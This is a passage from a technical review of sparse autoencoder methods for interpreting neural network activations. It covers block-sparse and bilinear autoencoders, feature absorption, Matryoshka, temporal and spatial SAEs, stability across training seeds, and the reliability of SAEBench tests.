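|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction quality preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
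| Average absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

*Absorption* occurs when the latent for a general feature sometimes fails to activate because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with L might not activate on "lion". The first-letter test scored individual latents for every method, so SASA's advantage there doesn't come from counting a whole block as one unit. But the advantage depends on the settings. With 60 active latents, average first-letter absorption was higher for SASA (10.7%) than for the best ordinary SAE (9.1%). Training also differed slightly, since only SASA received normalised activations.

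To test whether the methods distinguish family members, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the SASA block, or up to six latents from an ordinary SAE, that best detected a family such as weekdays. They then trained a classifier on the selected block or latents to identify which weekday the text mentioned. SASA's higher accuracy shows that its blocks keep the distinctions within a family together. When each method could use up to 24 atoms, the gap narrowed to 94.8% for SASA against 86.7% for the ordinary SAE, so other latents in the ordinary SAE held much of the missing information.

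In Mistral 7B, one SASA block arranged the months in a ring in calendar order. In prompts that called for a month, removing the activation's component in the block's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%. In other prompts, adding a vector from that subspace raised the total from 6% to 79%, while control vectors never raised it above 9%. These results show that the subspace affects whether the model names a month, but not that the model uses position on the ring to choose which month.

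Fel and colleagues suspected that block sparsity would suit language less well than images. SASA's results suggest that blocks are still useful for language, although reconstruction is somewhat worse and the blocks are somewhat harder to describe. The results also show how hard it is to decide what counts as one concept. A single block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. That could be one concept of calendar time or four concepts sharing a block.

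### Bilinear autoencoders

*Bilinear autoencoders* replace the usual weighted sum in a latent with a quadratic function of the activation. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) introduced them for this purpose, and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed the idea further. Each latent is

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx,

where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix. In two dimensions, this is a weighted sum of x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂.

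A quadratic latent can describe a curved set because the points where it takes a given value form a curve or curved surface. For example, if W is the identity matrix, then z = x₁² + x₂², and every point on the circle of radius 1 gives z = 1. A ReLU latent can only separate the two sides of a straight line. If one square has a negative weight, as in z = x₁² − x₂², the points with equal z form a hyperbola, and the latent is high when the first direction is present and the second is not.

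The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the products of all pairs of coordinates of x. For x = (0.6, 0.8), its rows are (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Each latent is a weighted sum of these entries, so the autoencoder is linear in xxᵀ but quadratic in x. The matrix is too large to write out for activations from a real network, but an algebraic shortcut gives the loss without it. A sparsity penalty favors latents that are close to a learned constant on all but a few inputs.

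Dooms and colleagues compared three restrictions on Wᵢ. An *atomic* latent is a single square, (w · x)². A *composite* latent is a weighted sum of a few squares from a shared list, and a *quadratic* latent can have any weights. On Qwen 3.5, a small language model, quadratic latents gave the lowest reconstruction error in every layer tested, followed by composite and then atomic ones. Flexibility partly explains this order, since composite latents include atomic ones as a special case, and quadratic latents include both.

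In one layer, five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents, while the unrestricted quadratic latents used nearly all dimensions. Low-dimensional features therefore appeared only when the researchers imposed them, by allowing only 0.1% of the composites' weights to be nonzero. The composite latents include one for specific years and one for the United States, which has small clusters for the separate tokens in "U.S."

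Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by just 15–50%, but the spaces spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Anyone who names a particular latent should therefore check whether it reappears in another run.

Squaring also discards the sign of x, because x and −x have the same xxᵀ. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage when both signs of a direction belong to one concept, but it would be a disadvantage in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which sometimes stored two different features in opposite directions. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing a latent changes the model's behaviour, so the evidence that Qwen uses these shapes is weaker than the evidence for SASA's month block.

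### Reading a block

An SAE latent gives a reader one number to interpret, while a block gives a length, which shows how strongly the concept is present, and a position, which shows which version of the concept it is. The individual latents inside a block have no meaning of their own. Suppose a hue has the latents (1, 0) in a block with two perpendicular atoms. If both atoms turn by 30 degrees within their plane, and the encoder turns with them, the same hue has the latents (0.87, −0.5). The length and the reconstruction are unchanged, so training does not favor one pair of atoms over the other.

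Fel and colleagues therefore ignore the learned axes. They collect a block's contributions over many inputs, find the principal components and plot the contributions along them. For images, they colour each patch by its first three components, so that different parts of a rabbit's face appear in different colours. The components are ordered by variance, but each one need not correspond to a separate concept. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, every direction in its plane has the same variance, so the choice of axes is arbitrary and only the arrangement of the points can be interpreted.

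Bilinear latents are closely related to block lengths. If an encoder has no constant term, a block's squared length is

‖E_g x‖² = xᵀ(E_gᵀE_g)x,

which is itself a quadratic latent without negative weights. Rotating the block's axes leaves the matrix E_gᵀE_g unchanged, so a bilinear latent has no internal axes to choose. To see where an input lies, however, one must project the activation onto the main eigenvectors of W, and these are again arbitrary when their eigenvalues are equal.

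| | BSF | SASA | Bilinear autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | Number and size of blocks; number active, or a penalty | Number and maximum size of blocks; number active; rank penalty | Number of latents; how many squares they may combine in total; sparsity penalty |
| Dimension of each unit | Up to the block size | Up to the block size, reduced by the penalty | Can differ between latents |
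| Measure of presence | Length of the block's latents | Length of the block's latents | Value of the latent |
| Position within the concept | Principal components of the block's contributions | Principal components of the block's latents | Projection onto the eigenvectors of W |

### When a plain SAE is the better choice

An ordinary SAE works better than a block for a concept that is a single direction with varying strength. A block would have spare dimensions, which other features may fill. Single atoms suit the weekday spokes in Llama for the same reason. A block is more useful when intermediate positions are meaningful, as with the orientation of a curve.

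Plain SAEs also work better when the reconstruction must preserve the model's predictions as closely as possible, or when each unit needs a short written description. In GPT-2, they outperformed SASA on both counts.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) makes the most closely matched comparison, using models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its SAEs were BSFs with blocks of one atom, trained on the same 52 million activations. In one experiment, the instruction named one object, and the researchers edited the activation at that word to make the robot pick up another. The robot put the other object in the basket in 93.3% of 60 trials with blocks of three atoms and in 75.0% with the SAE.

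The SAE did better when the researchers edited activations from the camera image to change where the model perceived the objects. They chose the edits on some scenes and tested them on others. The SAE's edits reproduced 97.3% of the effect of swapping in the complete activations, and the BSF's reproduced 84.6%. The BSF needed about 20 blocks and the SAE about 36 latents, but 20 blocks of three atoms contain about 60 latents, so the BSF's edits were more compact only when counted in blocks.

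## Building in hierarchy, time and spatial layout

Blocks and quadratic latents change what an SAE assumes about a single concept, but concepts also depend on each other. The word "snake" always begins with S, a passage usually keeps its topic from one word to the next, and neighbouring patches of a photograph often show the same object. These regularities aren't symmetries, because no transformation of the input produces them, and the loss of an ordinary SAE doesn't account for them.

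### How a narrow latent absorbs a general one

Suppose a model stores "begins with S" along a direction p and "the word snake" along a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation for "sand" is p and the activation for "snake" is p + c. Someone reading the dictionary would want one atom for each direction, with both latents active on "snake". But an SAE can reconstruct the two words equally well with a different pair of atoms:

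| | Atoms p and c | Atoms p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents on "sand" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latents on "snake" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty on "snake" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

As in the base64 example, the combined atom gives a lower L1 loss, so the latent for "begins with S" stays off on "snake". TopK has no L1 penalty, but the combined atom still reduces its error whenever latents are scarce. For example, the word might also carry a third perpendicular feature q of length 1, while only two latents may be active. With separate atoms for p, c and q, the SAE has to leave one out, and the squared error is 1. A combined atom for p and c leaves a latent free for q, so the error is 0.

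A single ReLU latent in an ordinary encoder can produce this gap. The score (p − c) · x is 1 for "sand" and 0 for "snake", so the latent can detect "begins with S, except snake". This is the absorption that SASA reduced in GPT-2. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that it lowers the loss when one feature never occurs without another.

They also trained small SAEs on four artificial features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the rarer feature's atom became the sum of the two features' directions, and the common feature's latent did not fire whenever the rarer feature was present. The common feature's atom still pointed in the right direction, so inspecting it would not have revealed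 that the latent failed to fire on those inputs.

### Absorption in Gemma

In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detects words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead. Its atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

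To check that the model uses this contribution, they asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the S direction from its atom, the effect disappeared.

To measure how often this happens, they count a case of absorption when the first-letter latents all fail to fire on a word that the probe classifies correctly, and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. This rate probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorption or the main latent is only weakened. The method also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already moved the letter information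 to another token.

Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds trained on Gemma. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Peng and colleagues saw broad latents return in very wide SAEs, but those SAEs also had more active latents, so absorption offered less benefit. Ordinary feature splitting is less of a problem, since separate latents for capital and lower-case L are easy to find and together cover the letter. Absorption leaves a latent that looks right but misses some cases unpredictably, which is a serious fault in a latent used to detect, say, deceptive behaviour.

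### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss so that absorption no longer pays. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the full dictionary. If x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents alone, the loss is

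‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖².

The smaller dictionaries sit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, and each has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents.

In the snake example, suppose the small dictionary contains only the atom p and the large one contains both atoms. The small dictionary's error on "snake" is 1 if the latent for "begins with S" is active, because c is missing, and 2 if the latent is off. The large dictionary reconstructs "snake" perfectly in either case, so absorption adds 1 to the loss. With an L1 penalty on the full list of latents, absorption would reduce the penalty by only 0.59λ, so it would lower the total loss only if λ were above about 1.7.

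This protection depends on a cut-off falling between the general latent and the narrow one. Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with the first cut-off at 2,048. If both latents are among the first 2,048, every reconstruction includes both, which restores the incentive for absorption.

Even so, the improvement was large. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

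| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Reconstruction was slightly worse, but with more active latents this hardly affected the model's predictions. Training took about 50% longer. The Matryoshka SAE was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. Its scores on most tests held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other SAEs often fell.

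The letter features were not an artefact of the nesting, because the test compares latents with probes trained on the raw activations, but the nesting does impose the order of the dictionary. Latents that help reconstruction a great deal come early, so a common but specific feature may come before a rare general one. The order also doesn't show which early latent is the parent of which later one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same features will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

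### Picking atoms one after another

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, keep a single dictionary but replace the encoder with *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm from signal processing:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder, r = x.
2. Take the dot product of r with every atom and pick the atom with the largest.
3. Add that dot product to the atom's latent, and subtract the atom's contribution from r.
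4. Repeat with the new remainder for a chosen number of steps.

An ordinary encoder computes all latents at once, so overlapping atoms interfere. Matching pursuit updates one latent at a time and subtracts what that step contributed before choosing the next. In the colour example, the mixture of red and green was x = (0.5, 0.866). Red and green match x equally well at first. If the algorithm starts with red at 0.5, it then adds green at 0.75 and another 0.375 of red. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.75, then 0.19, then 0.05, and further steps bring both latents closer to their true value of 1. The ordinary encoder's error on the same mixture was 0.25.

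For atoms of length 1, each step lowers the squared error by the square of the dot product, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse. But the method is slower because the steps have to run one after another.

This suits hierarchies because a narrow atom can describe what remains after a general one. Once the algorithm has subtracted p from "snake", only c is left. But training still rewards absorption. If the dictionary contains (p + c)/√2, its dot product with "snake" is 1.41, compared with 1 for p, so the algorithm picks the combined atom and never uses p, the "begins with S" atom. Matching pursuit therefore fixes the encoder without changing which dictionary gives the lowest loss when steps are limited. The algorithm also picks atoms in an order that reflects the size of their contributions, which need not match how general the concepts are.

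### Giving each latent a parent

*Tree SAE* (2026) builds the hierarchy into the latents by arranging them in layers and assigning each latent above the bottom layer a parent from any lower layer. A latent may be active only if its parent is. In the snake example, the latent for "snake" can't be active unless "begins with S" is, so a combined atom no longer reduces the number of active latents. An L1 penalty could still push the parent's strength close to zero, because the rule only requires the parent to be active.

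In a fixed tree, a latent whose parent is rarely active would hardly ever fire and would learn nothing, so *Tree SAE* moves latents to other parents during training.

The rule guarantees that children never fire without their parents, so seeing this pattern in a trained tree is not evidence that the network has a hierarchy. Parent–child pairs that recur across training runs, or that match probes trained separately on the two concepts, would be better evidence. Zhang and colleagues' convex-hull condition also rules out some trees, because other activations of the parent may lie inside the child's hull.

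### What an SAE assumes about time

Researchers usually train SAEs on activations from shuffled tokens, and the loss would be the same in any order. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, work out what this means in terms of probability. Minimising squared error plus a penalty λR(z) amounts to finding the most probable latents, if the noise is normally distributed and each list of latents has a prior probability proportional to exp(−λR(z)). The SAE adds up the penalty over tokens, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

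P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) · exp(−λR(z₂)) · … · exp(−λR(z_T)).

The prior treats the latents of different tokens as independent. It also sets the same expected number of latents for the first token of a text as for the five-hundredth.

Activations from two language models violated both assumptions. The estimated number of dimensions rose steadily with a token's position, but stayed almost flat in an artificial signal whose statistics did not change over time. A weighted sum of the preceding 500 activations could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. For comparison, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. (Real activations share some common directions, so unrelated text would explain more than that.)

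It is less clear how much harm the false assumption does. A prior is only a preference, and each activation already contains information about earlier words. An ordinary SAE can therefore use the same latents on neighbouring tokens, even though its loss doesn't reward this.

Lubana and colleagues propose *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer builds the predictable part from earlier tokens, and a TopK or BatchTopK SAE encodes the novel part that remains. To see what each part captures, they separated the slow and fast changes in the activations and compared them with the codes, using centred kernel alignment:

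| | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Some of this follows from the design, because the predictable part is a weighted average of earlier tokens, and averages change slowly. In a more informative experiment, the researchers gave Gemma a long random walk between nine words, such as "apple" and "car", with a made-up map determining which words could follow each other. Gemma had to learn this map from the prompt. When they replaced the last token's predictable code with the code for another word, Gemma's next prediction changed as the map implied for four of the nine words. Edits to the other codes had no such effect. This is causal evidence that the predictable code captures something the model uses, though the edit failed for most of the words.

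Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. Both explained 79% of the variance on web text, and on stories it explained 73% compared with the SAE's 72%. But the predictable code can use any number of latents, so the two methods were not compared at equal sparsity, and a reader can't treat that code as a short list of concepts. Training was also unstable on Llama until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a late layer of Llama, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that models discard context near the output, in which case ordinary SAEs may suit late layers well enough.

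### Temporal sparse autoencoders

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary encoder, which reads one token at a time, and changes only the loss. It sets aside 20% of the latents for high-level features, such as the topic of a passage, and the other 80% for details such as parts of speech. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and all the latents must also reconstruct it together.

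An additional *contrastive loss* applies only to the high-level latents. Each training batch contains pairs of adjacent tokens from N different texts. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the high-level latents of the current token in text i and those of the previous token in text j. The loss for text i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢ_N)) ],

and a matching term swaps the roles of current and previous tokens. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts gives a loss of 0.37. If the latents never changed at all, every similarity would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The comparison with other texts thus keeps the SAE from becoming smooth by ignoring its input.

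The table shows how much latents jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, and reconstruction quality for Gemma 2 2B. Smaller jumps mean smoother latents.

| | Temporal SAE | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps, high-level latents | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
| Jumps, remaining latents | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Jumps, all latents | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Variance explained | 75% | 75% | 76% |

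Overall smoothness barely changed. The method mostly sorted the latents into slow and fast ones, at almost no cost in reconstruction.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained probes on latents for tokens from exam questions. The temporal SAE beat both other types at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and was about as good at identifying parts of speech. The gain on subjects is better evidence, because identifying a token's question is close to what the contrastive loss directly trains for. In Pythia-160M, a small model, replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on differences between adjacent tokens lowered probe accuracy on subjects by 0.07.

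The latents were also more useful for steering. Across 30 features, adding a high-level atom was more likely than the alternatives to change the subject of Gemma's text while keeping it coherent. Strong steering with ordinary latents tended to make the model repeat words.

The encoder processes only one activation at a time, so the smoothness must come from information about the topic in each activation, not from averaging over tokens. When the researchers spliced unrelated texts together, some latents kept firing after the subject had changed. Since the encoder has no memory, Gemma's activations must still have carried traces of the earlier text. However, which slow features the encoder learns depends partly on the tool's design. When the researchers compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11 and accuracy on parts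 of speech fell by 0.10.

### Tying neighbouring patches together

Vision transformers cut an image into a grid of patches and treat each patch as a token. An ordinary SAE often leaves gaps in the area it marks as an object, or explains neighbouring patches of the same lawn with different atoms. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces both problems to the same assumption of independence, applied here to space. The SAE treats each patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the loss.

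An initial check showed that DINOv2's activations depend on spatial layout. A patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image, so a shared subject doesn't fully explain the dependence.

Their *Spatial-SAE* gives each patch i a smooth code sᵢ and a local code rᵢ, which add up to its latents. For every pair of neighbours, the loss includes

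‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²,

so it rewards neighbours for having similar smooth codes and different local ones. (A further penalty on the size of the local codes stops the negative term from growing without limit.) The encoder estimates a patch's smooth code from its neighbours alone and then fits the local code to whatever the smooth code fails to explain.

On artificial images with known features, the Spatial-SAE matched the features' activity better than an ordinary SAE in all 300 settings with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85% with ReLU. Its reconstruction was worse in every setting except those with JumpReLU, where it was always better. The artificial features were mostly smooth by design, though Mencattini and colleagues avoided generating them from the model their method assumes.

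They also tested DINOv2 on photographs with labelled outlines. With TopK, the best latent for each label reached 65.4% of a linear probe's F1 on average, compared with 57.5% for an ordinary SAE. Reconstruction was worse than the ordinary SAE's, especially in fine detail. The ordinary SAE explained 0.11 more of the variance for patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 more for those that change from patch to patch.

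Mencattini and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off because concepts usually cover several patches. But edges, textures and small objects depend on fine detail, and a test based on labelled regions favours latents shaped like regions. Some of the continuity also comes from the method itself. The smooth code does not depend on the patch it describes, so it will indicate grass wherever the surrounding patches are grass.

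Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, avoid this by leaving the encoder alone. They group the patches of an image into regions, using their distance and how much attention the model pays from one to another, and add penalties to the training loss. For each latent, one penalty is

(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_G)²,

where a_g measures the latent's activity in region g. A latent with activity 1 in each of two regions costs 4, while two latents that each keep to one region cost 2 in total. This encourages latents to specialise, but it also discourages one latent from marking two dogs in different corners of a picture. Another penalty encourages the patches within a region to share a small set of latents.

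In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, the average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) between a latent's patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Explained variance stayed above 99%, with 180–215 active latents instead of 256. However, Liao and colleagues made the test regions with the same grouping method they used in training, so the score partly measures how well training met its objective.

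Their other results are mixed. They used a separate vision-language model to score the similarity of the examples that activate each latent. For latents that respond to both images and text, the image score rose in all four layers tested, from 0.492 to 0.518 in layer 15. For latents that respond only to images, it fell in three of the four. The share of latents responding to both dropped from 68% to 40% in layer 15, so part of the gain may come from a change in which latents belong to that group. In a separate test of the penalties, patches in the same region shared fewer latents with the penalties than without them (an average overlap of 0.153 versus 0.199).

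## Checking a trained dictionary

A structured dictionary shows structure even when the network has none. To find out what came from the network, researchers can train the dictionary again or compare it with one that could learn very little.

### Retraining with another seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, keeping the activations and their order the same. An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the atoms. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least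 0.7.

By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

The unshared latents had less accurate written descriptions on average, but some descriptions were very good, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses features that a person would find meaningful. The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

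Too little training data also makes features unreliable, and the usual scores don't reveal it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents passed the same matching rule with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already very close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. In two of the three example pairs in the paper, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. With different seeds, the agreement would presumably be even lower.

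Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a random subset converges on the same features as one trained on all the data. The proof requires, among other conditions, that all the best solutions contain the same features. A concept spread evenly around a circle violates this condition because its atoms can rotate together without changing the loss, so more data won't stabilise them. A fair test for a block would compare the planes that the atoms span rather than the individual atoms.

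### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a *canonical* list of features, meaning a unique and complete list whose features cannot be broken down further.

One way to test a smaller SAE for completeness is to insert latents from a larger one. If inserting a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and if the error rises, it duplicates information already there. In a test on GPT-2 SAEs, most latents whose atom had a cosine below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE lowered the error. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 of this kind compared with one half its size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activate it, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs,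 while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

Missing features are compatible with Peng and colleagues' atomic theory, in which larger dictionaries recover rarer atoms, but a result from Leask and colleagues is harder to reconcile with it. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a large SAE, as if the atoms were activations. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to rebuild each original atom. It split the atom for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German topics and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

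The sparsity penalty favours compound atoms, which combine several features, even when those features vary independently. For example, with three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a coloured shape, while a dictionary of nine atoms, one for each combination, needs only one.

The decomposition explained just 55% of the variance in the atoms, and an SAE returns some decomposition for any list of vectors. The parts also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which is better evidence that the parts are real. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

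### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries more stable by keeping every atom inside the convex hull of the activations. They first reduce the activations to 32,000 representative points by clustering. Each atom must then be a weighted average of these points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For example, the points (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the atom (1.4, 1.0), and no allowed weights can move it outside the triangle formed by the points. Because clustering misses the extreme points of the hull, a relaxed version adds a small learned correction to each atom.

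The table gives the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different training runs, with four runs per method on activations from the image model DINOv2. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its atoms from data points.

| Method | Variance explained | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| L1 SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |
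| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |

The relaxed version gained much stability with almost no loss in reconstruction. On collages of four objects drawn from a known set, its best single latent for each object detected that object's presence with an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 81% for a TopK SAE. The 81% is poor, since always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of possible objects.

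Some of the stability may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the representative points, so runs that share those points start with the same dictionary regardless of the seed. Training an ordinary SAE from the same points would show how much the initialization contributes.

Agreement between runs of an Archetypal SAE is also weaker evidence about the network than agreement between unconstrained runs, because the method itself enforces stability. If hues evenly fill a circle, for example, the fixed representative points could make every run return the same atoms, even though nothing in the network distinguishes those atoms from other points on the circle. The method is still useful to someone who needs the same list of features each time. Fel and colleagues tested it only on image models.

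### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers judge most new SAEs for language models by their scores on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed, then used the spread of the scores to calculate how far apart two scores from single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

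| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probe on 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests set latents to zero. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as gender instead of profession, and checks whether zeroing the latents for that cue corrects the classifier. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) checks whether zeroing the latents for one class lowers the accuracy of only that class's probe.

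SCR and TPP both had worse problems than noise. With 500 latents removed, their scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 SAEs on them. At its standard setting of ten latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained SAEs. TPP scores at the same setting barely correlated with how well the atoms matched the true directions. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

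Probing did much better. Its rank correlation with atom quality was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But probing stops distinguishing between SAEs once they are good. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average cosine between an SAE's atoms and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Small changes in design are especially hard to judge. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. On several tests, including the probe on one latent, a different version scored best with each seed. Only seven of 34 measures separated the versions reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Anyone comparing similar SAEs therefore needs several training runs of each, because rerunning the test on one SAE doesn't capture the variation between seeds.

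The artificial data consisted of fixed directions, so the audit doesn't show how these tests handle circular or block-structured features. A probe restricted to one latent will underrate any dictionary designed to spread a concept over several.

A high probing score should also be compared with the score of a simple baseline. Chanin reports that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when training data were scarce, labels were noisy, or the test data differed from the training data. An SAE may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody has labelled.

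### Comparing with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how well an SAE scores when part of it is frozen or restricted during training. In one control, the atoms keep their random starting directions and only the encoder learns. In another, the encoder's directions stay random while its thresholds and the atoms learn. In the mildest control, the atoms can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

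The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The reconstruction scores are for JumpReLU SAEs, and the other scores are for BatchTopK SAEs. The editing test swaps latents to change one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

| Measure | Fully trained | Atoms near start | Atoms fixed | Encoder directions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
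| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probe on one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The mildest control is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its atoms are far from random. A cosine of 0.8 lets an atom turn by 37 degrees from its starting direction. An atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for typical random directions. Reconstruction and editing were clearly worse when the atoms or the encoder's directions were completely fixed.

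The tie on probing is the most worrying result. The encoder still learns when the atoms are fixed, so some of its latents may detect real features. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will also match a concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are right.

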